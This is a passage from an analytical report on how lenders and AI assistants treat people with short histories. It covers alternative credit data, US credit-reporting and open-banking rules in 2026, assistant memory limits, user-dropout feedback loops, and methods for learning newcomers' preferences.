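Adding bank data raised approvals by half a percentage point with either logistic regression or XGBoost, while switching from logistic regression to XGBoost raised them by 2.5 points. When the logistic regression used a commercial credit score instead of the detailed file, adding bank data raised approvals by one point.

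These are averages over people who mostly had good credit files already. The data included only people with both a bank account and a loan. Zhao and Cochran then removed the 2,588 people without a credit score, so the test included none of the unscored people whom alternative data is supposed to help. They also removed almost a third of the original 750,266 people because the bank data didn't show six months of a regularly used checking account. The researchers expect larger gains for people with little credit history, which is plausible because these people's files contain less information, but this sample can't confirm it.

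An earlier FinRegLab study used data from six nonbank financial companies. Flourish Ventures, a FinRegLab partner, reports in *Six Lender Study Finds Cash Flow Data Useful for Extending Credit* that measures from bank accounts predicted repayment across the companies' different customers and products. The finding supports the use of bank data, but predicting repayment is easier than improving on a score the lender already has.

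Zhao and Cochran also simulated lenders that accept more risk. For these lenders, adding bank data raised approvals less or lowered them, but it also meant fewer loans to people who later defaulted. As in the earlier example of noisy scores, better data may lead a lenient lender to reject some people it would otherwise have approved, although it may also spare them a default.

### Schools, jobs and phones

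In *Invisible Primes* (2022), Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and colleagues studied an online lender whose model included education and employment. They compared its decisions with those of a traditional model the lender kept for regulatory reporting. Applicants would have been 70% more likely to be rejected under the traditional model. Those who benefited most from the lender's model were "invisible primes", people who have low credit scores and short credit histories but seldom default.

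Education and employment data may not account for all of this difference, because the two models could also have differed in method. In Zhao and Cochran's comparison, the method mattered more than the additional data.

Critics object that such gains go to people who were good risks all along. This is true by definition for invisible primes, but a lender could reply that the purpose is to find them, since a thin file causes lenders to refuse people who would have repaid. The objection is stronger against the broader claim that alternative data will help credit invisible people, because more information about someone who can't afford a loan doesn't make the loan affordable. But the gains aren't limited to people with clean records. In Zhao and Cochran's simulations, the improved models raised approvals especially for people with recent bad marks on their files.

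Education can also act as a proxy for race or class, even though US law keeps race out of scoring models. Suppose graduates of one college default at a rate of 4% and graduates of another at 8%, because students at the first more often have parents who can cover an emergency. A model that uses college would give different risk estimates to two graduates with the same job, savings and family support. If Black students are more likely to attend the second college, they would get the higher estimate more often.

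A lender might reply that adding education still gets more disadvantaged applicants approved than a credit score alone would. That may be true, and the lender can test it. The lender can also check whether an applicant's college still predicts default once the model includes the applicant's own income and account history. If not, the lender can drop the college from the model without making its predictions less accurate. Otherwise, the college is a proxy for something the lender hasn't measured and that an individual graduate may not share.

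*On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2020) tested whether digital footprints, the traces people leave when they visit a website, can predict default. The study covered about 270,000 purchases from a German online furniture shop that let customers pay after delivery. Ten simple footprint variables, including the device, the time of day and mistakes in typing an email address, predicted default slightly better than a credit bureau score (AUC of 0.696 against 0.683). Combining the variables with the score raised the AUC to 0.736.

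The footprint worked at least as well for customers without a bureau score, which is more direct evidence on thin files than the FinRegLab study provides. But paying for a sofa within weeks is very different from repaying a loan over years, and the bureau score was a weak benchmark in this setting. A customer's phone brand can also be a proxy for income, since some brands cost more. Once people know which variables count, they can improve their scores by ordering in the afternoon and checking their spelling, without becoming any more likely to pay.

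### When a missed bill is worse than no record

Rent and utility bills are closer to loan payments, but adding them to credit files can hurt people. Wu (2026), in *Promoting Access to Credit for Everyday Americans*, made this case to a congressional subcommittee on behalf of the National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers. Wu opposes "full-file" reporting, which includes late payments as well as on-time ones. In a Census Bureau survey, 23.7% of all households and 37.4% of those with incomes under $50,000 had missed or underpaid a utility bill in the past year.

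Wu argues that each of these households would have had a negative entry under full-file reporting. That probably overstates the number, because it assumes that every company would report every shortfall, including a bill paid a few days late. Even so, the survey suggests that negative entries could be common among the people the policy is meant to help.

Whether a low score is better than none, as supporters argue, depends on how a company treats people without a score. Suppose 63 of 100 unscored people pay every bill and 37 miss one. If a lender refuses all 100, reporting their payments can help some of the 63 get approved and does little harm to the other 37 with that lender. But some US states require insurers to treat a missing score as neutral, so a bad record there could raise the price of insurance for the 37. Many landlords also turn away applicants with any record of late rent, according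 to Wu, so the same entry might prevent someone from renting a flat.

A missed payment doesn't always mean a person couldn't pay. In some places, tenants may withhold rent when a home has no heating. Wu cites a New York landlord who used rent reporting against tenants who had withheld rent over broken lifts, rats and frequent loss of heat and hot water. In Massachusetts, utilities may not cut off certain low-income households with elderly or disabled members. Full-file reporting could discourage those households from relying on that protection.

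The record can also be wrong. Wu describes a case in which Experian failed to remove a $38 debt from a man's file. The debt belonged to his dead father, and it lowered the son's score by 72 points. Such an error could do more damage in a file with little else in it.

One alternative is to report only on-time payments, an option California already requires landlords to offer tenants. Wu prefers to let applicants share their bank transactions, which Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies central to the American mortgage market, already accept to verify rent. A lender can then see regular payments without the landlord sending anything to a credit bureau, so a missed payment need not hurt the applicant's next rental application.

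### Whether applicants can refuse

Asking applicants for permission to use their data protects them less when refusing can hurt their chances of getting a loan. Suppose that 80 of 100 applicants without credit scores have healthy bank accounts, and that 90% of them agree to share their account data, compared with 10% of the other 20. Of the 26 people who refuse, only eight have healthy accounts. A lender who knows this will estimate a 31% chance that someone who refuses has a healthy account, down from 80% before anyone was asked. People who refuse only because they value their privacy now look risky, which pushes more of them to share and makes those who still refuse look even riskier.

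The Federal Reserve takes a more favourable view, noting that giving express permission increases people's control over their data. An unscored applicant whom lenders would have refused anyway also loses nothing by being asked for bank data. But someone with a modest credit score could lose if lenders began to expect bank data from everybody. A rule against holding a refusal against an applicant would address this, but regulators might struggle to enforce it, because a lender could offer its best terms to people who share.

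People may also give permission without knowing the consequences. The Federal Reserve notes that some people don't understand how their spending affects a lender's decision, and calls for more research on how clearly lenders explain this.

### US rules in late 2026

Federal law doesn't forbid landlords or utilities from reporting payments, but some states require the customer's consent. The Credit Access and Inclusion Act would override those state laws. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 5402* (2026) would allow reporting of rent, utility and telecom payments "notwithstanding any other provision of law", and doesn't require consent. In testimony that predates this version, Wu said the bill would cancel privacy protections in California, New Jersey, Washington and Wisconsin.

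The amended text partly meets one objection: a gas or electricity company could not report a balance as late while the customer was keeping to a payment plan for it. Tenants who withhold rent would have no similar protection. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would study the effects on consumers within two years of the law's passage, but after the reporting had begun.

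The National Taxpayers Union's *Financial Services Committee Should Support Adding More Data to Credit Reporting* backs the Credit Access and Inclusion Act as a way for working-class Americans to build credit. The Office of Rep. Young Kim (2026), the bill's sponsor, still cites an estimate of 26 million credit invisible Americans, which the CFPB has corrected. The bill passed its committee 28 to 23, according to America's Credit Unions' *No NDAA vote this week, HFSC clears anti-fraud bills*. It reached the full House on September 1, when it still needed votes in both chambers (U.S. House of Representatives, *Credit Access and Inclusion Act of 2026*, 2026).

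The *Expanding Access to Credit through Consumer-Permissioned Data Act*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026, would require mortgage lenders to consider certain additional credit information.

The rules for sharing bank data are also unsettled. The Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* explains the CFPB's 2024 rule, which required banks with at least $850 million in assets to give customers and the companies they authorize electronic access to 24 months of transactions. The largest institutions originally had until April 2026 to comply. But a federal court suspended the deadlines in October 2025, as the CFPB's *Personal financial data rights* notes, and the agency is reconsidering the rule.

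In August 2026 the CFPB sent a new open banking proposal to the White House for review without publishing its content, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Spotlights Data-Access Fees* (2026) reported that the agency planned to lift the ban on banks charging other companies for data access. Experts expected either banks or financial technology firms to sue, depending on the fees, according to Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026).

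Fees would matter most for small loans. The Federal Reserve calculates that a $500 loan repaid in three instalments at 36% annual interest brings in about $30. A $3 charge for the applicant's data would take a tenth of that before the lender's other costs. People with thin files often need to start with small loans, so a fee that barely affects a mortgage could make bank data too expensive to use for their loans.

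### Guessing preferences from identity

An assistant can replace the population average with the average for a newcomer's apparent group. Suppose differences between groups account for a share s of the variance in how long people like their letters. With no personal data, using the group average lowers the average squared error from τ² to (1 − s)τ². Setting this equal to the error after n observations of a person's own choices shows what the group label is worth:

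n = (σ²/τ²) × s / (1 − s).

In the letter example, σ²/τ² is 4. If nationality explained 5% of the variance between users, knowing it would be as informative as 0.21 observations. A single draft the user had accepted would be more informative, unless nationality explained over 20% of that variance.

Guessing from group averages reduces the total error but gives a worse guess to many people who are unlike their group. Suppose two equally large groups want drafts of 278 and 322 words on average. If preferences within each group follow a normal distribution, using these averages instead of the overall average of 300 improves the guess for 55% of people and worsens it for 45%. A member of the first group who wants 500 words now gets a draft that is 222 words too short instead of 200.

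Real profiles carry some information. Given the profiles that Kirk and colleagues supplied, GPT-4o picked people's favourite conversations more often than chance, but it was wrong about most people.

Models also make such guesses without a profile. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) wrote artificial conversations that contained stereotypical cues about the user, then examined the models' internal activity and asked the models about the user. The models inferred demographic traits from the cues, and for several groups the inference persisted even after the user explicitly claimed a different identity.

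This gives the weaker evidence more weight. A direct statement leaves little doubt, so it should almost completely override a noisy hint such as a hobby. Neplenbroek and colleagues largely corrected the problem by training a simple classifier on the model's internal activity and using it to shift that activity towards the user's stated identity. They built their conversations around stereotypes, so the results don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary chats.

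An assistant can't infer what a person wants just from knowing their identity, either. The nurse's Tigrinya could mean she has roots in Eritrea or Ethiopia. Even if she told the assistant which, it still wouldn't know how firm she wanted to be with her landlord.

### Profiles that don't reveal preferences

*VIBE-BENCH* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can work out a preference from evidence on a different subject. It contains 3,504 invented people, each with two to four conversations about work and hobbies. In one task, the person describes a distressing event, and the model has to offer a way of coping that suits their personality, such as looking at the event differently. In the other, the model judges whether someone's occupation matches their leisure interests.

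| Method | Suitable coping strategy (%) | Occupation and interests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 21.5 | 50.0 |
| Full history in the prompt | 18.4 | 60.8 |
| Summary of the history | 24.2 | 62.2 |
| Passages retrieved by meaning | 22.7 | 55.7 |
| Further training on the task | 18.0 | 84.0 |

Each figure is an average over six models, though the last row uses a different set of models. For coping strategies, the models did slightly worse with the full history than with none. The difference is about four of the 128 test cases per model, so it could be chance. But two to four conversations about a person's work and hobbies clearly gave the models little help in choosing how to comfort that person.

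The conversations did contain the relevant clues, since two models trained to identify personality from them were over 96% accurate. Inferring a coping strategy from the personality was harder. Trained models chose correctly in 57% and 68% of cases when the researchers stated the relevant trait outright, leaving only that step. They scored 100% when the history stated the preferred strategy itself.

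A higher score on the benchmark may not mean better service. Its correct answers come from average relationships between personality and coping strategies, so a model scores well by giving each person what people with that personality tend to favour, though a real introvert may want something else. Jiang and colleagues call these relationships weak priors for cases where the user has revealed nothing relevant, and warn that they should not override what a person says. They found that models struggle to guess the favoured strategies, but because they used invented users, they could not test whether a correct guess would please a real person.

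### A live trial of group-based priors

*LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (Lee and Kang, 2026) describes a trial that tested guesses based on demographics with real readers at Naver Webtoon, a South Korean comics platform. The trial used a feature that shows readers other people's comments to interest them in a comic. New comments had no click history, but the platform already knew the readers' gender and age.

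For each comment, the system estimates the chance of a click separately for eight groups of readers, defined by gender and age. Each estimate is a range of plausible values that narrows as the comment is shown more often. The system draws a random value from each range and shows the ten comments with the highest values, so comments with uncertain estimates are sometimes shown and can collect clicks.

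The four-week trial compared three starting estimates, each with about 595,000 users. The control gave every comment the same very uncertain estimate. In the gender version, GPT-4.1 scored each comment's general appeal, then adjusted the score for female and male readers. In the content version, it instead raised the score of comments that expressed what was distinctive about the comic. GPT-4.1's scores counted as much as 40 showings, while the median comment was shown 12 times in a week, so the starting estimate usually outweighed the evidence from showings.

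Readers clicked on 1.82% of comments in the control and 1.85% in the gender version, a difference that could be due to chance. The rate was lower in the content version, at 1.72%. But among comments that had been shown 10 to 49 times, both versions had higher click rates than the control, by 9.5% in the gender version and 7.8% in the content version.

These two gains are similar, which suggests that much of the benefit came from what both versions shared, the score for general appeal and the heavier starting weight. The control was also easy to beat, because its starting estimate implied a 50% chance of a click. A version with the appeal score alone would have shown how much the guesses about gender added.

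The gender adjustment also helped some groups more than others. Clicks rose by 13.8% among boys aged 17 and under, but none of the four female groups showed a clear change. If a developer used gender to guess what new users of an assistant wanted, a small improvement in the average could conceal a similar imbalance.

### Conduct or resemblance

Before using substitute data, a lender or developer can ask whether it describes the person's own conduct or only a group the person resembles. One test is whether the data would distinguish two members of the same group who behave differently. Overdraft and rent records would distinguish them, but nationality would not. A degree is partly a person's own achievement, but a model that scores applicants by their college relies on how other graduates repaid their loans.

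Data about a person's conduct still needs checking. The $38 debt looked like evidence about the son but came from his father's conduct, and unpaid rent may reflect a dispute about heating. A typing mistake in an email address is certainly the customer's own, but being their own mistake is a poor reason by itself to charge them more for a loan.

Group data can be acceptable when a wrong guess does little harm and the person can correct it immediately. An assistant might greet a new user in the main language of her country if it switches as soon as she writes in another. A rejected loan applicant has no such chance to correct the lender, so the case for judging her by her group is much weaker.

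The nurse in Bologna wrote her request in Italian, and her own choice of language is a good reason to answer in Italian. Her name and first language don't show whether she wants a short letter, simple words or a polite tone. If she deletes half the first draft, the assistant has probably learned more about her taste in letters than it could from her nationality.

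## Why some histories stay short

A correction to one letter improves the next one only if the user comes back and the assistant still has a record of the correction. The nurse in Bologna would meet both conditions within weeks if she began using an assistant every day. Other people's histories may stay short for years because they seldom use assistants, because a company or employer limits memory, or because they delete their chats. Bad service could also keep histories short by driving away the people a system has the least data about.

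### People who seldom use assistants

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 5,119 US adults by the Pew Research Center, a polling organization. In February 2026, 24% of adults used chatbots daily, 25% used them several times a week or less, and 51% did not use them. The first column of figures below shows daily use by age in the same survey (Pew Research Center, 2026), and the other two show how use of ChatGPT has grown.

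| Age | Uses chatbots daily, 2026 (%) | Ever uses ChatGPT, 2023 (%) | Ever uses ChatGPT, 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 33 | 61 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 21 | 55 |
| 50–64 | 19 | 13 | 37 |
| 65 and over | 7 | 4 | 19 |

About three-quarters of people aged 65 and over never use chatbots. Of those who do, fewer than a third use them daily, compared with about half of chatbot users of all ages. Older people are therefore less likely to have a history, and those who have one probably add to it more slowly.

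About seven in ten non-users told Pew they were unlikely to start within a year, and only 5% thought it highly likely. Six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason, ahead of concerns about privacy and accuracy.

### Limits set by plan, country and employer

Memory takes computing power, and companies have often offered it to paying customers first. When free ChatGPT users first got a memory of past chats, it covered days, compared with months for subscribers, according to TechRadar's *Free ChatGPT users can finally stop re-explaining themselves in every session*. In June 2026 OpenAI wrote that it had cut the computing needed to serve its newer memory to free users about fivefold, which made it practical to offer them that version. Claude's memory reached free users in March 2026, according to Syracuse University, though only subscribers can ask Claude to search their old chats.

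Location has mattered too. ChatGPT's 2025 upgrade initially left out the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to The Decoder. In February 2026, Gemini's memory of past chats began reaching free users everywhere except Europe (9to5Google, 2026). Google later announced the feature for British users, with the setting on by default (*Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*).

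Google says Personal Intelligence, which connects Gemini to Gmail and other apps, is still unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the UK and Nigeria. So the nurse in Bologna can't use it to make up for her lack of chats, even if she has fifteen years of email. Official limits aren't always accurate, though. Keverenge reports that Gemini's screen for editing memory, officially for American subscribers, also worked on a free account abroad.

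Google restricts Personal Intelligence to adults. On ChatGPT, a parent can manage the memory settings on a teenager's linked account, so a teenager who chats every day may still have little stored history.

Employers can also keep a history short. Anthropic leaves memory off on its Team and Enterprise plans until the organization's owner turns it on, and doesn't offer it to organizations with certain health-privacy or public-sector agreements. If an owner later turns memory off, everyone in the organization permanently loses what it contained. Without memory, a town-hall clerk could use Claude every day for years and still have to explain her job in each new chat.

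### Deleted, private and shared histories

Google deletes a user's Gemini activity after 18 months by default, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. If the man who asks about his tax return every April uses Gemini, only last year's conversation will still be on file each time he comes back. If each April supplies one observation, his history would never get a weight above 0.20, the weight of a single observation in the earlier example about letter length, however many years he used Gemini. He can choose 36 months or no automatic deletion, but if he chooses three months, he will start from nothing every year. Only instructions he has explicitly asked Gemini to save remain until he deletes them.

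ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all offer private chats that create no memories. Someone who uses Gemini on a library computer without signing in also builds no history, because Gemini doesn't link those chats to an account. OpenAI says that if a user turns memory off for a while, ChatGPT may later create memories from chats that remain in the user's history, whereas Claude never adds conversations held while memory was paused.

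Many people have reasons to withhold personal information from AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that roughly seven in ten US adults expect AI to make their personal information less secure. Someone who uses private chats for health, money and family problems may have a long history of chats about recipes but no record of the subjects where personal details would help most.

A longer record isn't always better for the user, either. Claude never saves immigration status, even on request. If the nurse is waiting for a new residence permit, she has to mention it each time it matters, but the information can't surface in an unrelated chat or leak from her stored memory. People who choose a short history for such reasons may be willing to accept less personal answers. It is harder to call the choice free if they would gladly share the details with a company they trusted.

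Sharing an account can produce a long history that fits nobody. Suppose a woman who wants 500-word letters shares an account with her husband, who wants 200-word letters, and each supplies 18 observations. Their 36 observations average 350 words, and the assistant combines them with a population average of 300 to estimate 345. If the observations were all hers, she would get 480 words on average with 36 of them and 340 with one. Her husband would be better off with no history, because the population average of 300 is closer to 200 than 345 is.

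Having several accounts causes a milder problem. If a person splits 24 observations equally between two accounts, the weight on her own data falls from 0.86 to 0.75 in each. The split may help if she wants different letters at work and at home.

### How bad service can shrink a group

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled what happens when people leave a system because it serves them badly. In each round, users get results and decide whether to stay, new people arrive, and the developer retrains the system on data from everyone now using it. For each group,

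users next round = users this round × retention rate + new arrivals.

A group's retention rate falls as its average loss, a measure of the system's errors, rises. If the group shrinks, it contributes less to the next round of training. The system may then serve the group even worse, causing more members to leave.

Suppose a group makes up 10% of users and keeps 80% of its members each month, while everyone else keeps 90%. Without new arrivals, the group's share after a year is

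0.1 × 0.8¹² / (0.1 × 0.8¹² + 0.9 × 0.9¹²) ≈ 2.6%.

Now suppose there are 1,000 users at the start and 100 new people join each month, 10 of them from the minority. The majority stays at 900 because 90 leave and 90 arrive each month. The minority shrinks from 100 towards 50, the level at which 10 leave and 10 arrive each month.

These two cases keep the retention rates fixed. To include the feedback from training, suppose the minority's retention rate falls by one percentage point for every point of share it loses.

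| Minority's share of users | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrivals | 10% | 2.6% | 0.7% | 0% |
| New arrivals, fixed retention | 10% | 5.6% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| New arrivals, retention falls with share | 10% | 4.6% | 4.1% | 4.1% |

New arrivals keep the minority group from disappearing, but its members still have shorter histories. With 80% retention, the average person stays five months, compared with ten months at 90%. At any time, many of the group's members are newcomers, even though the group has been there from the start. New users might also stop arriving if disappointed users warned their friends.

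Hashimoto and colleagues show that the loop can start even when both groups are the same size and get equally good service. In one of their examples, half the users want the answer −1 and half want +1, but the system gives everyone the same number. A user's loss is the squared distance between that number and the answer she wants, and her chance of staying is e^(−loss). Ordinary training produces the average, zero, so everyone has a loss of 1 and a 37% chance of staying.

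Say each group has 1,000 users and gets 632 new arrivals per round, just enough to replace those who leave. If chance changes the numbers to 1,010 and 990, the average moves to 0.01, slightly closer to what the larger group wants. The larger group now keeps 37.5% of its members and the smaller one keeps 36.1%, so after one round the numbers are about 1,011 and 989. The difference has grown from 20 people to 22, and it keeps growing by about a tenth per round at first. Eventually the system gives one group exactly what it wants. New arrivals can't prevent this, because in this example perfectly satisfied users never leave, so their group grows without limit.

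### Limiting the worst group's loss

Hashimoto and colleagues propose using distributionally robust optimization, which replaces the average loss with an upper limit on the loss of any group above a chosen minimum size. Training minimizes the highest average loss across many possible weightings of the data, including ones that count only a single small group. The developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group.

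In practice, training ignores every example whose loss is below a threshold and, for the rest, squares the amount by which the loss exceeds it. With a threshold of 0.5, losses of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.5 count as 0, 0.04 and 1. The worst-served users then dominate training, whoever they are. If this keeps every group's loss low enough, the retention formula guarantees that no group falls below the minimum size. The researchers acknowledge that this condition is hard to check in a real system.

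In the first simulation, a system sorted examples from two equally large groups into two classes. With ordinary training, its accuracy for one group usually began to fall rapidly after about 300 rounds. With the robust method, accuracy held at about 80%.

They then tested autocomplete, software that suggests the next word as someone types. They trained ten versions on tweets, five with each method, and varied the share of tweets in African-American English from 10% to 90%. Each paid online worker used one version to copy ten tweets in either that dialect or standard American English, then rated it from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using such a system.

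The researchers estimated from these 1,000 responses that the robust method would raise median satisfaction among users of the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0, and retention from 70% to 85%. Users of standard English would do slightly worse. The rise in retention would halve the proportion of minority-dialect users who leave each round, which would double the group's eventual size if arrivals stayed the same.

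Hashimoto and colleagues did not observe real departures. They calculated them by putting real people's answers into their retention formula, because a live experiment would have cost too much. The workers also copied tweets they were given and may not have spoken the dialect themselves.

The robust method has the same weakness as the extra weight Cai and colleagues gave to badly served users, because high losses can also come from noise or from someone deliberately feeding the system bad data. Hashimoto and colleagues consider the robust method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminal justice or admissions, where the groups it protects may not be the ones that have historically faced discrimination.

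### Whether assistants show the dropout loop

Researchers have modelled the dropout loop, but nobody appears to have shown it in a deployed assistant. To show it, they would need to find that a group of users got worse answers, left more often because of them, and got even worse answers after the assistant was retrained.

Usage data from Anthropic (2026) fits part of this account. In February 2026, people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had successful conversations about five percentage points more often than newer users. The difference was about three points when comparing the same kind of task, and four after also adjusting for language, country and choice of model. Claude itself judged whether each conversation succeeded.

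Anthropic suggests that people may learn to use Claude better, but notes that its data leaves out everyone who had quit. Departures alone could produce a four-point difference. Suppose half of new users succeed in 50% of their conversations and the other half in 80%, for an average of 65%. If 30% of the first group and 52% of the second are still using Claude after six months, their average success rate is 69%, even though nobody has improved. Memory probably doesn't explain the difference for free users, who got it only the following month.

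The loop may be weaker in assistants than in the model, where each new version learns only from current users, because assistants also learn from web text and paid annotators. But OpenAI may train on personal chats unless users switch this off, so that part of the data is missing both people who leave and people who opt out.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Rejected borrowers can keep being rejected because they get no chance to show that they would repay. Suppose a lender approves only groups of applicants it expects to repay at least 90% of the time. It estimates 85% for a group whose true rate is 95%, so it rejects them all. Since it makes no loans to them, it collects no repayments that could correct the estimate, and their credit histories stay short. If it had overestimated a group's repayment rate instead, it would have made the loans, seen the defaults and lowered its estimate. Mistakes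 against applicants therefore last longer than mistakes in their favour. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the lender's decisions determine which outcomes it can observe.

Assistants likewise get no feedback on answers they never give. If a system always offers the translator of medieval charters two smooth translations, the translator's choice can't show a preference for a literal one. When ChatGPT withholds an answer from an adult it has mistaken for a teenager, no conversation can show that the answer would have been harmless. The comics platform in the earlier trial partly avoided this problem by occasionally showing comments with uncertain estimates. The translator can also ask for a literal version, but a newcomer may not know what to ask for.

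### Evidence that short histories grow

For many people, a short history is temporary. The share of US adults without a credit record fell by about half between 2010 and 2020, and most young people without one get one by age 30. But the decline doesn't show that the people who lacked records in 2010 later got them, and old records can become too stale to score.

The use of assistants is spreading too. Pew Research Center found that the share of people aged 65 and over who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 4% in 2023 to 19% in 2026, although a change in the question's wording makes the final year's rise less certain. Adults under 30 were about eight times as likely as this group to have used it in 2023 and about three times as likely in 2026, but the gap grew from 29 to 42 percentage points. Free users and people in the UK have also gained memory features that they initially lacked.

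Anthropic found that use of Claude per person was becoming more equal across US states but less equal across countries. At the current pace, the states would reach roughly the same level in five to nine years. The 20 countries with the heaviest use accounted for 48% of the total after adjusting for population, up from 45% in the previous report.

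## Remedies: asking, importing, opting out and auditing

An assistant can learn a newcomer's preferences without months of use by asking her about them or importing her records from another assistant. People who want to leave no history still need good answers, and only an audit can establish who gets worse service despite these remedies.

### Choosing what to ask

Suppose half of the newcomers who write to a landlord want a firm letter and half want a friendly one. Before it writes, the assistant can ask one question, either whether to cite tenancy law or whether to put the date at the top. Of those who want a firm letter, 90% want the law cited, compared with 10% of those who want a friendly one. Half of each group want the date at the top.

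The answers to both questions are equally hard to predict. But if the user wants the law cited, the chance that she wants a firm letter rises from 50% to 90%, while her answer about the date leaves it at 50%. Entropy expresses this uncertainty in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 1 bit at a probability of 50% and 0.47 bits at 90% or 10%. Asking about the law therefore removes 0.53 bits on average, while asking about the date removes none, so the assistant should ask about the law.

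*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPE, a system that learns from other people's complete profiles which preferences go together. It then asks a new user five questions, choosing each based on the earlier answers. In one example, CAPE next asks about humour if the user likes a conversational tone, or about formal definitions if the user rejects it.

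The researchers scored answers on a scale from 0, for an answer written with no information about preferences, to 100, for one written with the user's full profile. CAPE's average scores ranged from 77 to 87 across four subject areas. Answers written for the average user, without asking any questions, averaged 72 to 82. The five questions therefore added only four to six points.

The users were simulated, and the researchers excluded preferences that fewer than three users shared. A system that picks questions this way would tend to neglect such rare preferences anyway. If half of all users want short letters, asking about length removes one bit of uncertainty. If 1% want every doubtful reading flagged, even a perfectly reliable answer removes only 0.08 bits on average. If it could ask only five questions, the system would probably never ask the translator of medieval charters about doubtful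 readings. An open question, such as "Is there anything unusual you need?", would give the translator a chance to mention them.

*Agentic-Priors* (2026) has a language model estimate a person's preferences from a one-sentence profile before the person has made any choices. This could mean asking the person fewer questions, but it carries the same risk of stereotyping as other guesses based on identity.

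### Learning from choices between answers

People can find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to describe what they want. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses such choices to estimate how much weight a new user gives to a few shared reward functions. Unlike in LoRe, the weights can be negative, so the system can represent a user who dislikes what a function rewards. It still cannot represent a taste that none of the functions captures.

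For each comparison, the system generates two answers for which its prediction of the user's choice is most uncertain. Fifteen comparisons chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. With simulated users, personalized answers beat the original model's answers 77% of the time after five choices, 83% after ten and 85% after 20.

The researchers also tested the method on 28 volunteers. Each made 15 choices for the system to learn from and 15 more to test it. In the test choices, they preferred the personalized answer to GPT-4o's usual one 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The volunteers did not see answers adapted to their shared tastes, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from adapting to each person. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment with PRISM participants, most of the gain did not come from adapting to each person.

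The estimated weights may still be far off after a few choices. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticizes existing methods for representing each user by a single set of weights without indicating how uncertain those weights are.

*HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) learns from choices the user makes during normal conversations, so it doesn't need a separate round of questions. It keeps five written guesses about what the user wants, such as concise instructions, and gives more weight to guesses that predict the user's choices. If two guesses start with equal weight, and one gave the user's choice an 80% probability while the other gave it 30%, their weights become 73% and 27%.

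After 20 turns on PRISM, HyperTrace predicted 61% of choices correctly, compared with 54% for the next best method. Its accuracy had risen by 22 percentage points since the first turn, but some of that rise may be because PRISM offers fewer answers to choose from in later turns.

The system skipped about half of the turns because they contained no useful evidence of a preference. Shen and colleagues tested only people with more than 20 turns. The man who asks about his tax return every April would need about six years to reach 20 turns if his conversations were as long as the average one in PRISM. HyperTrace also needs users to choose between answers, but an ordinary chat usually offers only one.

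### The cost of answering

Comparing fifteen pairs of 150-word answers means reading 4,500 words. That takes 18 minutes at 250 words a minute, or 30 minutes at 150, a speed more typical of someone reading in a second language. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark of clarifying questions, penalizes them mainly for the text the assistant generates, not for the user's effort.

A question saves the user time if

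p × r > q,

where p is the chance that the assistant would otherwise guess wrong, r is the time needed to correct the result, and q is the time needed to answer. If a correction takes two minutes and an answer takes 15 seconds, the question is worthwhile when p is above 12.5%. For someone who needs 45 seconds to answer in a second language, the threshold rises to 37.5%, unless corrections take her three times as long too. Letting her tap an option or answer in her first language would lower the cost.

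Skipping the question can burden her as well. Zhou and colleagues, who varied the fluency of English requests, use the term "equity cost" for the extra turns that less fluent writers need to repair a weak first answer. The system also estimates p from the population, which is a problem for atypical users. If 95% of people want a smooth translation, the system is unlikely to ask the translator what she wants, even though its guess is wrong for her every time.

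Models have also been poor at using what users tell them. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) instructed 21 models to find out a simulated user's preferences before solving a problem. In 61 of 210 combinations of model and task, the models' responses suited the user worse than responses written without asking. The models asked only about 1.5 questions on average, though they were allowed five.

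Accuracy fell from 65.2% without personalization to 60.1% after the models asked questions. It was 61.8% when the models had the full profile from the start, so most of the loss came from adapting to preferences rather than from the extra conversation. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

Asking users questions can also make them less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people judged an assistant's answers about everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock. Some answers broke a requirement stated in the request. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, and the assistant followed those preferences.

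| Result | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Average time reading an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were especially likely to miss faults in the parts of an answer that those questions covered. They accepted 60% of answers with such a fault, compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere. For example, someone who had asked to install a lock themselves might get a plan in which they did so but the lock arrived after the deadline.

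Few participants found the questions burdensome, but every participant spoke English as a first language. An assistant has the most reason to ask newcomers questions, so they may also be the most likely to stop checking its answers. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the system should check the parts of an answer that its questions covered.

### Bringing a history from another assistant

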